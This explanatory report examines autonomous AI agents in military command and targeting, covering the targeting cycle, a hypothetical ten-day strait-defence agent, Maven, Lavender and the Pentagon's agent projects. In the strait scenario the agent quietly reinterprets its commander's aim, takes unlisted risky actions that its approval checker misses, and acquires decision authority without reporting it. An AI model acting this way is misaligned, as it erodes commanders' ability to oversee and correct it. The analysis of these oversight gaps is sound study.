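# Long-running autonomous systems in warfare and security: how they could change decisions and their execution

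## What is an autonomous operational system, and how does it differ from earlier military automation?

An autonomous operational system is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an assigned military or security task over a long period. The task might be guarding an air base, watching a stretch of sea or hunting intruders in a computer network. A person sets the aim and some limits. The system then decides what to do next, does it, checks the result and continues for hours, days or conceivably months.

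Armed forces have automated parts of this for decades, mostly through two separate kinds of system. One is the decision-support system, software that gathers information and proposes options but leaves the decision and the action to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software back to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on intricate decision trees. The other is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against incoming missiles, has worked this way since 1980, and more than twenty countries have adopted it from the United States Navy, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026). The Phalanx can do only one task, whereas an autonomous operational system would both develop options and act on them, on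 an ongoing basis.

### Command, control and the loop

Command and control is the direction of a military force. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions as events unfold. For example, an admiral exercises command by ordering a squadron to keep a strait open for a week. Moving two of the ships north on the third day because a submarine has appeared there is control. These definitions do not specify who performs either function, so whether a machine has taken over some of the control is a separate question from whether doctrine permits it.

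This moment-to-moment process is usually described with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American colonel John Boyd. Orienting means using experience and context to make sense of what one has observed. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. Decision-support software fits into the first three steps. Wood and colleagues place sifting raw intelligence under observing and orienting, and ranking courses of action (candidate plans put before a commander) under deciding.

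However, as Richard and colleagues point out, the loop follows a single decision-maker and omits who must authorise what, or how a headquarters deals with the units below it. This omission matters for an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts towards a goal over many steps. If an agent chooses which sensors to query, it has already determined what information the commander will reason about. This transfers a small amount of authority to the agent, quite possibly without anyone having decided to do so.

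### The targeting cycle, and where people stand in it

For strikes, the loop takes a more bureaucratic form called the targeting cycle, or kill chain, which covers the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In NATO's version, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which types of target staff may consider. Staff then find candidates, assess what each contributes to the enemy's operations, and check the quality of the intelligence. Each candidate is then reviewed to determine whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Staff rank those that pass in a list, and the approved targets go to the units that will carry out the strikes. Before firing, the crew must still positively identify what they are about to strike as the target on the list.

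NATO calls this process deliberate targeting. For targets that appear too late to go through it, forces use dynamic targeting, which applies the same criteria faster and with less paperwork. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Both processes involve a long series of separate judgments that narrow the choice of target, and Sari argues that a force could in principle hand each judgment to a machine. Software already does some of the work at every stage, but Sari finds no existing system that does all of it.

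A person is commonly said to be *in* the loop if they must approve each action, *on* the loop if they can watch and stop the system, and *out* of the loop if they have no part once it is running. These terms work well enough for a single shot but poorly for a long operation, because the human role can change from one step to the next. A system guarding a base might wait for approval before firing, move its patrol drones while an officer watches, and retune its radars with nobody watching.

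### Four functions, and how long they run

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system's autonomy has to be described by four levels instead of one. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate. Its main test is how automation affects the human operator's performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

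These functions describe one pass through a task. For a system that makes thousands of passes on its own, the grid should also include how long the system runs. One precedent is the framework for autonomous systems that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed in 2012. Mission timelines were part of one of its three facets, according to ClearanceJobs's *unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012). According to a memorandum at the front of the board's own report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the value of these machines lies more in "potentially unlimited persistent capabilities" than in replacing people one for one.

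The duration that matters is the time a system runs between one human decision about its task and the next, while making choices that depend on its earlier ones. Total running time is a poor measure because it would rank naval mines first. Navies have used mines for centuries, and a mine can lie in wait for years, but it makes only one choice, on terms its builders fixed beforehand.

Four cases show how the grid works.

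The Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it hit, without operator input during the engagement. All four functions are fully automated. Its narrow task has made this tolerable. Sari notes that systems of this type have so far mostly faced targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Each engagement is over in seconds, and the gun applies the same rules to the next missile.

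The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains how it works. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It orbits and searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives when it has a confirmed match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Before launch, people judge that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match has to be, but the weapon selects the particular radar it hits.

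A targeting recommender does none of that. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a certain address, and then raises an alert for a person to verify. People still choose the target and carry out the strike, at least formally. Sari adds that in some cases this kind of automation reduces the operator's decision to confirmation.

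The fourth case is a hypothetical agent that runs a base's defence for a month. The commander orders it to keep the runway open, shoot down attacking drones, leave civil aircraft alone and fire at nothing beyond a certain line. Within those limits, the agent decides where to send patrols, which radars to keep quiet, when to jam, how many interceptors to hold back and when to order more. Richard and colleagues sketch systems that would do parts of this job. One maintains a shared picture of a naval task group across changes of watch, and another proposes new assignments for units as they become free, without being asked. In their scenarios these systems only advise, whereas the base-defence agent acts on its own proposals. Whether today's models could do this for a month is a separate question.

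| Case | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out | Run between human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Machine | Machine | Machine: fire or hold | Machine | Seconds per engagement |
| Harpy munition | Machine | Machine, using a library people built | Machine: which radar to hit | Machine | One flight, one strike |
| Habsora recommender | Mostly machine | Machine | People, prompted by the machine | People | Every proposal stops at a person |
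| Base-defence agent (hypothetical) | Machine, which picks its own sources | Machine | Machine, from a wide range of actions | Machine, through weapons, drones and software | Up to a month |

### What joining decision and execution changes

The Phalanx row and the agent row have "machine" in the same four places, so full automation of a lethal task is more than forty years old and is not what is new about the agent. The agent differs from the gun because it automates control, in the strict sense of changing the arrangements as the situation changes, rather than just the firing of a shot. Until now, officers and their staffs have done that job.

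Suppose that on day three the agent reads a few probing flights as a sign that the real attack will come from the north, and moves sensors there. By day nine it therefore has better information about the north than about the south, and it thins out the southern defences. Each step may be reasonable given the one before, but no officer ever reviewed the reading on day three. Richard and colleagues describe the general mechanism. Since each step feeds the next, variation accumulates along the chain, and two runs from identical starting points can end up far apart. A system that only recommends actions could make the same mistake, but a person would see its proposal to thin out the south. By Sari's definition, decision support always has at least one layer of human decision between the output and the use of force. A system that carries out its own recommendations removes that layer.

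Sari gives a reason to doubt that weapons will go this way soon. A munition carries far less computing power than a headquarters, so for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons should perform only the last few selection tasks, such as matching an object to a profile. That seems right for a munition. The argument is weaker for an agent that runs on the headquarters' computers and gives orders to the weapons from there.

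### Why "AI" and "autonomous" mislead

Both words cause problems when people apply them to a whole system. Wood and colleagues want these debates to avoid the term "AI" as far as possible, because it covers everything from face recognition to logistics planning, and an objection to one use often doesn't apply to another. The term also doesn't separate weapons from other systems, which is the distinction most people care about. Some autonomous weapons don't rely on AI, as Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), and Habsora relies on AI but is not a weapon.

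The word "autonomous" raises a different problem, because a system can have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole, as Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They want anyone who uses the word to specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. The Defense Science Board's definition, quoted by Bornstein (2015) in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, similarly applies autonomy to "a particular action of a system", which becomes automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. The base-defence agent might be free to control its sensors but have no authority to fire beyond the line, and calling the whole agent "autonomous" or "supervised" hides that difference.

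The board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, 2012). This is true but not very reassuring, because the phrase covers even someone who switches a system on and comes back after a month.

### The quarrel over definitions

Governments have argued for more than a decade about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both describe it as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, though the American definition specifies that this means after activation. France has used a much narrower definition that covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude both the Phalanx and the Harpy. The chair of a United Nations expert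 group told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to InfoCom's account in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the report's working description is one or more weapons that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention.

Much of the argument concerned the verb "identify", which the group dropped in May 2025 and put back that December. The worry is that with three verbs in the list, a state could give a person a token part in one of them and claim that its weapon falls outside the description. Sari considers the list a mistake in any case, because people always do some of the identifying and selecting in advance, when they choose the category of target and set the threshold for a match. Sari thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the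 system.

The chair's explanation to the group, recorded in a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, partly addresses this. Under that explanation, whether a system falls within the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The personnel planning an attack have chosen the target if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but if they name only a category and the system finds the members, the system is covered. An agent ordered to shoot down attacking drones would therefore count, even if it spent most of the month on patrol schedules and supply orders.

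None of these definitions mentions how long a system operates. Duration comes up only in proposed restrictions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the same expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the duration and scope of such weapons' operations. The ICRC proposes similar limits. The definitions therefore put a two-second burst from a ship's gun in the same class as a month-long defence of an air base. They also wouldn't cover an agent that asked an officer to choose the target of every shot but ran everything else about the defence by itself.

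## How does such a system turn a commander's order into action?

An order such as "keep the strait open" does not specify how to carry it out. Someone has to work out what the order requires, divide the work, gather information, give instructions and notice when the plan has stopped working. The staff does this in a headquarters, and a set of software parts built around one or more AI models does it in an autonomous operational system.

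In an invented example, a naval commander orders a system to watch a strait for ten days and keep its shipping lane open to merchant traffic. The system has ten surveillance drones, three uncrewed boats with mine-hunting sonar and a chain of coastal radars. It needs approval to fire on anything, destroy an object, enter the neighbouring state's waters or close the lane. Watch officers take turns at its console in eight-hour shifts.

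### The parts

Richard and colleagues assembled a generic architecture for such a system from the technical and policy literature. They don't claim that any fielded system matches it exactly.

The officer enters the order through the *operator interface*, and also uses it to receive recommendations, monitor the system and override it. The order is in ordinary language, so the system has to interpret it like any other input. "Open" could mean free of mines, delays or foreign warships, and the system would act differently over the ten days depending on which meaning it chose.

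The *orchestrator*, the program that runs the job, splits the order into tasks and calls the *model*, which interprets the situation, reasons about it and picks the next action. The model only produces output such as text, so it needs *tools* to affect anything. These are the resources the system is declared able to call, and here they include the radars, the drones' control software, a weather service and the supply database.

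*Memory* covers the current session's working notes, anything the system keeps from earlier sessions, and the records it can search. *Delegated agents* are copies of the system, or specialised agents, that take tasks from the orchestrator. The *environment* is everything else, including the water, the ships, the networks, and possibly an adversary trying to fool the sensors.

In a typical turn of the loop, the orchestrator sends the model the order, the relevant notes from memory and the list of tools. The model returns a next step, such as sending a drone to look at an unidentified vessel. Software checks that the step is within the commander's limits, then passes it to the drone. The drone's report goes into memory, and the orchestrator calls the model again.

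### Ten days in the strait

Richard and colleagues identify seven properties that make these systems hard to test with the usual methods. These properties also have military consequences, and all seven would appear in the strait.

On day one the orchestrator splits the order into four tasks: identify every vessel, search the lane for mines, keep enough drones fuelled and flying, and warn merchant ships of hazards. It gives each task to a separate agent. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, explain that dividing work this way lets agents solve the smaller problems in parallel and keep revising the plan as the situation changes.

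Richard and colleagues call this property *multi-agent coordination and delegation*. Its weakness is that the whole plan can fail even when every agent does its job well. The agent identifying vessels might plan for eight drones in the air while the agent managing fuel plans for six. Staff officers can catch such a mismatch when they talk to each other, but in this system the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

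The system then chooses its sources, a step called *proactive information seeking*. Suppose it relies on radars and merchant ships' transponder signals, and sends drones wherever the two disagree. It seldom queries an allied navy's reporting network, because the answers come slowly. These choices are sensible, but the system both identifies the gaps in the picture and decides how to fill them, so if it overlooks a gap, the officer has no sign that anything is missing.

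On day four two drones crash, and the system redistributes the other eight. It devises the reassignments itself instead of choosing from a prewritten list, which makes this an *open-ended action space*. Moving a spare drone between landing sites is routine, but removing a tanker convoy's scout drone an hour before the convoy enters the lane could be the most dangerous decision of the week. Richard and colleagues give a similar pair of examples with land units, and point out that a tester sorting actions by type would put both in the same class. A system permitted to reassign drones can do either, even if the commander didn't mean to allow removing the scout.

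On day five the allied navy connects the feed from its patrol aircraft directly to the system. The system can gain new sources and tools after it enters service, which is called *expanding integration*. Although the aircraft feed is technically just one more source, the ally brings its own rules on secrecy and the use of force, and the configuration that the commander's staff approved on day one is now out of date.

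By the end of that day the watch has changed about fifteen times, and the system's *persistent memory* provides most of the continuity. On day two the system concluded that some fishing boats near the northern entrance were harmless. It stored this conclusion beside the observations, and each new officer has inherited both as part of the picture. As Richard and colleagues note, the officer can't tell the conclusion from the observations. If one of those boats begins laying mines on day six, it will still be recorded as harmless, and nobody on watch will remember making that judgment.

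Fog comes down on day seven and traffic builds up, so the system moves drones from the mine search to preventing collisions. Richard and colleagues call this *objective flexibility*. The commander might well have wanted this, or the system may have drifted into treating "open" as meaning "busy". The officer sees the same drone movements in either case.

The variation that builds up along a chain of steps is called *accumulated non-determinism*. Because of it, a neighbouring headquarters couldn't predict where the drones will be by running its own copy of the system.

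On day eight a sonar boat finds an object on the seabed that looks like a mine, and the system must stop until a person approves its next step. Richard and colleagues describe how software can enforce such a rule, using a checker that blocks the model's calls to restricted tools until a person authorises them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published an argument that commanders who cannot set limits of this kind will not be able to field autonomous systems with confidence. That seems right, but the checker blocks only what is on its list. Nobody listed withdrawing the convoy's scout drone, because moving a drone doesn't sound dangerous, so the system can do it without approval.

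In this invented case, the decisions fall as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the watch officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Aim, duration and limits | Commander | The order |
| What "open" means in practice | System, unless it asks | Nothing, unless the officer enquires |
| How to divide the work | System | A list of tasks |
| Which sources to query | System | The resulting picture |
| Where drones go after the crash | System, within its limits | New positions, after the fact |
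| Whether to connect the ally's feed | The two navies | One more source |
| What passes to the next watch | System | Observations and conclusions mixed together |
| Whether collisions now matter more than mines | System | Drones moving |
| Whether to destroy the object or close the lane | Commander | A request, with evidence the system selected |

### How authority moves without an order

The system makes six of these nine decisions. The commander knowingly handed over perhaps two of those six: how to divide the work and how to move the drones.

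*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) describes any approach to running a force along three dimensions: who decides, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. A decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authority on a certain kind of choice. That acceptance can rest on law or regulation, but also on practice, merit or force of personality. Alberts and Hayes are concerned with where an organisation actually sits on these dimensions, which may differ from where its doctrine puts it.

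A system can therefore acquire a decision right without anyone formally granting it. If the watch officers let every reassignment stand for a week, the system becomes the accepted authority on where drones go. Richard and colleagues argue that once officers approve nearly every proposal, the system is in effect making the decisions, so they recommend recording how often officers reject a proposal and why.

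The system also changes the other two dimensions, who talks to whom and who knows what. The officers who used to settle fuel and surveillance between them no longer need to talk. The reason the fishing boats count as harmless is stored in the system, and no officer knows it. Alberts and Hayes treat decision rights as the most fundamental of the three dimensions, because those rights shape who talks to whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. In the strait, who knows what also affects decision rights. An officer who doesn't know why the boats count as harmless is in a poor position to overrule the system about them, so the right to decide becomes harder to take back.

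In human forces, too, who decides can change without an order. Alberts and Hayes describe a unit that runs into an ambush. Its commander reacts without waiting for a new plan from headquarters, then reports what has happened and asks for support. Headquarters therefore soon learns that the commander has taken over the decision. The system in the strait would report the new drone positions, but nothing in particular would prompt it to report that it had become the authority on them.

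Alberts and Hayes treat changing the aim during an operation as part of command, not control. A system that decides "open" means "busy" has changed the aim, and nobody delegated that decision to it. The line between command and control is hard to enforce, though, because they count *interpreting* the aim as part of control, and a series of small reinterpretations can add up to a new aim.

According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), traditional command models assume that people exercise authority through separate decisions at identifiable moments, which can break down when machines adapt quickly and at scale. In the strait, the commander has two such moments in the first eight days, one when giving the order and one when the sonar boat finds the object.

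### A machine as a subordinate

Armies have long given subordinates an aim and left the method to them. This is mission command, which Western armed forces took from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*. According to the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility*, they adopted it, as the Prussians had, because war moves faster than orders and communications fail. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, lists the seven principles of the US Army's doctrine as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

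In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that armed forces should treat agents as subordinates under this philosophy rather than as tools. The evidence comes from several dozen agents that Nichols runs on computers in a basement to find underpriced AI hardware and buy it before scalpers can. They work around the clock within their commander's intent, even when the commander is out of reach.

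Mission command lets subordinates use their initiative within the commander's intent, and this carries over to autonomous systems. If jamming cuts the link to the strait on day six, a system given the commander's aim can keep searching for mines with whatever it has left, as a good lieutenant would, while a machine with a fixed script would either continue the script or stop.

Much of the rest does not carry over to an agent, starting with shared training. Alberts and Hayes argue that a force can spread decisions widely only if its people understand the intent, the options and which option suits which circumstances, and if trust and competence are high. They cite Nelson at Trafalgar, whose captains knew their own ships and the enemy's tactics, and met several times to discuss the plan. An agent can read the plan, but it hasn't spent years learning what its commander takes for granted.

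An agent may also complete a hard task and then fail an easy one, which a person usually wouldn't. Nichols reports that in task results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen an agent do a hard job therefore can't assume that it will manage an easy one, as they would with a lieutenant. This is why Nichols wants units to qualify agents task by task.

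Legal duty doesn't transfer to an agent either. A person whom a commander puts into a position becomes answerable for what they do in it. Nichols accepts that an agent does not, and concludes that commanders must own all of the risk. A human subordinate can also refuse an unethical order. Dash Dalrymple warns in a 2024 thesis, included in Air University's *Mission Command* guide to writing on the subject, that delegating decisions to AI could remove this check. A checker can block actions that someone thought to list, but it won't identify an unlisted action as wrong.

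A lieutenant knows that carelessly losing a tanker may lead to a court martial, and so has a reason to be careful. Engineers can retrain or delete a model that loses one, but a commander can't count on the threat of this to make the model careful.

The main disagreement is over whether agents can grasp intent. Annett and Giordano say that agents cannot yet interpret it accurately, and want human command to stay active at every level. Nichols says that they can, but that learning to convey it took repeated failure. A flat "cannot" now looks too strong, because according to Nichols, leading models by August 2026 completed about half of tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours, which requires them to infer a good deal from a short instruction. But buying cheap graphics cards has a clear measure of success, and a mistake costs only a little money. The order to keep a strait open has neither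 advantage, so the graphics-card example is little evidence of how a system would interpret it.

### Smaller staffs and earlier decisions

If agents can do staff work, armed forces may need fewer staff officers. Headquarters still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. They grew to handle new kinds of information, and Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) describes the result as diminishing returns and a "coordination nightmare". Large command posts also give off electronic emissions that an enemy can detect.

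In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (Belfer Center, 2024), Farnell and Coffey made an early case for using agents. They expected agents to help draft courses of action and then write the many orders that follow from the chosen one, which they thought would save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) go further and offer three redesigns of the staff itself.

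- The Networked Staff keeps the traditional sections but shrinks them and gives each its own agent. The intelligence agent's estimate of what the enemy might do goes straight to the agent that plans fires. People review the output, which may slow things down, and the design is brittle if the links between the agents break.
- The Relational Staff turns the sections into agents and groups them in competing teams, each able to run a whole planning cycle in seconds. One team might plan to defend an area while another plans a pre-emptive strike, and the commander chooses. This depends heavily on the commander, who needs enough experience to ask the right questions.
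- The Adaptive Staff organises the work around planning, execution and assessment. A small human staff works through a planning agent, while other agents keep correcting the plan for readiness, supplies and likely enemy movements.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff scored highest against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike campaign, and a landing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the scoring. Experienced officers helped develop and criticise the designs in three workshops, but no headquarters tried them out, so the ranking is weak evidence about how real staffs would perform. According to their summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at the company Scale AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for a long series of experiments with competing designs.

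People still make the decisions in all three versions, so the system in the strait goes further than Jensen and Strohmeyer propose. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, rejects that step. It argues that the commercial model, in which agents are the "primary drivers", is inappropriate for military command, partly because human commanders can deliberately slow things down.

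A subtler problem would arise even if every agent worked well. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has more influence upstream, in design, programming and authorisation, than at the moment of action. In the strait, somebody decided that moving a drone would need no approval, and somebody else decided that conclusions and observations would go into the same memory. These people shaped the ten days more than any watch officer did, and they may have been contractors who made their choices years earlier without considering a strait.

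The officers are still answerable. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations and must take responsibility for them, despite having neither produced nor reviewed them and being unable to fully audit them. Training might help. According to *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), many untrained users let the model replace their own critical thinking. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can audit the agents' recommendations and take over when the networks fail. But a smaller staff has fewer people to do that, and they will have had less practice doing the work by hand.

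## Which decisions do AI systems already prepare or shape in headquarters?

Armed forces already use AI for a good deal of headquarters work, above all to find, rank and assign targets. The systems that have been used in combat prepare decisions for people to approve. Systems built from AI agents are newer, and most public evidence about them comes from announcements and trials.

### How Maven prepares a strike

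Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the American military's best-known decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for threats. Analysts at the time often spent sixteen-hour days watching video, according to testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

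The system now covers most of the targeting cycle. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. An officer picks out something to attack, such as a missile launcher, and moves it into a targeting workflow. In a Pentagon demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, this took a few mouse clicks.
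3. The software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike, and generates courses of action that specify the direction of attack and the munition.
4. The officer chooses one, and the order goes out.
5. After the strike, the system reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or senior officers, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Claude was one part of a larger system, according to Defense One (2026), which disputes some press reports that treated it as central to the whole operation. The Pentagon has since barred Claude in a dispute over its permitted uses.

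Maven also helps carry out decisions. Once a person approves an artillery target, it sends the target data and the fire order to the right battery through the Army's existing fire-control software, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can run with a person approving the target and the software connecting the other steps from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

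Maven therefore automates much of the first two functions in the grid from the first section, acquiring and analysing information. It also recommends a decision and handles the clerical work of carrying it out. For some artillery targets, the main difference between Maven and a system that executes its own recommendations is that a person must approve them first.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people there could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a comparison supporters often quote. Sensors and networks also improved over those nineteen years, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

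Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco and to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Every American combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function) has it. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which brings stable funding, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

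### What the war on Iran shows about it

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By the 38th day, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets.

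Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" the 13,000 strikes and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region from weeks to hours. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Israel may have used Maven too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that both militaries were running operations with it.

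The figure of 1,000 targets is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. American planners normally need 72 hours to prepare a day's air sorties, so they presumably planned most of the first day's strikes before the war began. The figure mainly shows how fast US forces carried out a prepared plan. The later pace is better evidence, because by then staffs had to keep finding and assigning new targets. According to a think-tank estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. But that pace also depended on thousands of people and a very large air force, and Stanley's testimony does not separate targets that software found first from those analysts already had on file.

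It is also unclear how carefully people checked the targets. Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, so this average doesn't show how long people spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the review windows "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's strikes also hit a girls' school in Minab, and investigators have not publicly established what part, if any, AI played in that.

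By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted the target list. But in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Maven was built for a narrower task than judging whether the strikes were achieving anything.

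### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems have a longer public record in combat, though that record rests largely on anonymous sources. Habsora (in English, "the Gospel"), the targeting recommender described in the first section, mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposes people. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 described Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

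According to the same report, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officer could hardly have re-examined the evidence in that time, but the approval still counts as a human decision under most of the definitions in the first section.

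The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the requirements of international law. Part of this dispute is over words, because the same software could be called a database that scores people or a system that identifies militants. Outsiders have no records that would show how much independent examination takes place.

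### Agents arrive in headquarters

Maven mostly responds when an officer asks or clicks. The Pentagon's newer projects are meant to work without waiting for a request.

Thunderforge was an early project to bring AI into headquarters planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced it in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor. The plan was to provide AI agents to the American commands for the Pacific and Europe, where they would help staff draft campaign plans and test them in simulations. The prototype contract shows what the Pentagon wanted but provides little evidence of how well the agents plan.

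Agent Network followed on 25 June 2026. It is meant to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving the commander options, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). Agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and the contractors include Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. According to MeriTalk, the system will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

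The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk describes the arrangement slightly differently, placing people in "supervisory roles". An officer who supervises a network of agents is on the loop for much of its work, even if every strike still needs approval. The agents also choose what reaches the commander, which gives them some authority over the decision, as it did for the system in the strait.

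Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) quotes two kinds of doubt. One comes from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues from computing theory that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it processes. He concludes that the model must eventually make errors on tasks that need more computation. This is a fair point about a model answering on its own, but it matters less for an agent that can use an ordinary program for the heavy calculation, as a planner would.

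The other doubt is whether the Pentagon can manage so many agents. One of its intelligence security officials said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. This is plausible given the scale, since the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through its internal AI platform by May 2026, according to Stanley's testimony. The testimony's examples are modest, such as searching the federal legal code, but an office that struggles to keep track of agents doing research will find it harder with agents involved in targeting.

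### What is documented in China

Public information about China's work on decision-support systems comes mostly from research papers and procurement notices. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that China is experimenting with these systems at the strategic and tactical levels, and that Israel and Ukraine have adopted theirs.

In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a virtual commander at a joint operations college in Shijiazhuang that took the place of a human commander in simulated campaigns in a laboratory. The same year, Reuters reported that researchers with military ties had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions. In 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared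 with 48 hours for human planners.

The virtual commander is the closest of these to an autonomous operational system, because it both makes decisions and carries them out, though only in a simulation. The Xi'an figure measures the speed of the assessments but not their quality. None of the three shows what a Chinese headquarters uses day to day. The Chinese military publishes little about its operations, so the systems it uses could be more or less advanced than those in its papers.

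### Can AI plan better than officers?

The best public numbers on AI's role in headquarters decisions come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one step of battle management, and military personnel test them in a simulated fight. The first sprint, in April 2025, involved American and Canadian personnel, and an officer quoted by AFCEA said it showed faster and better decisions.

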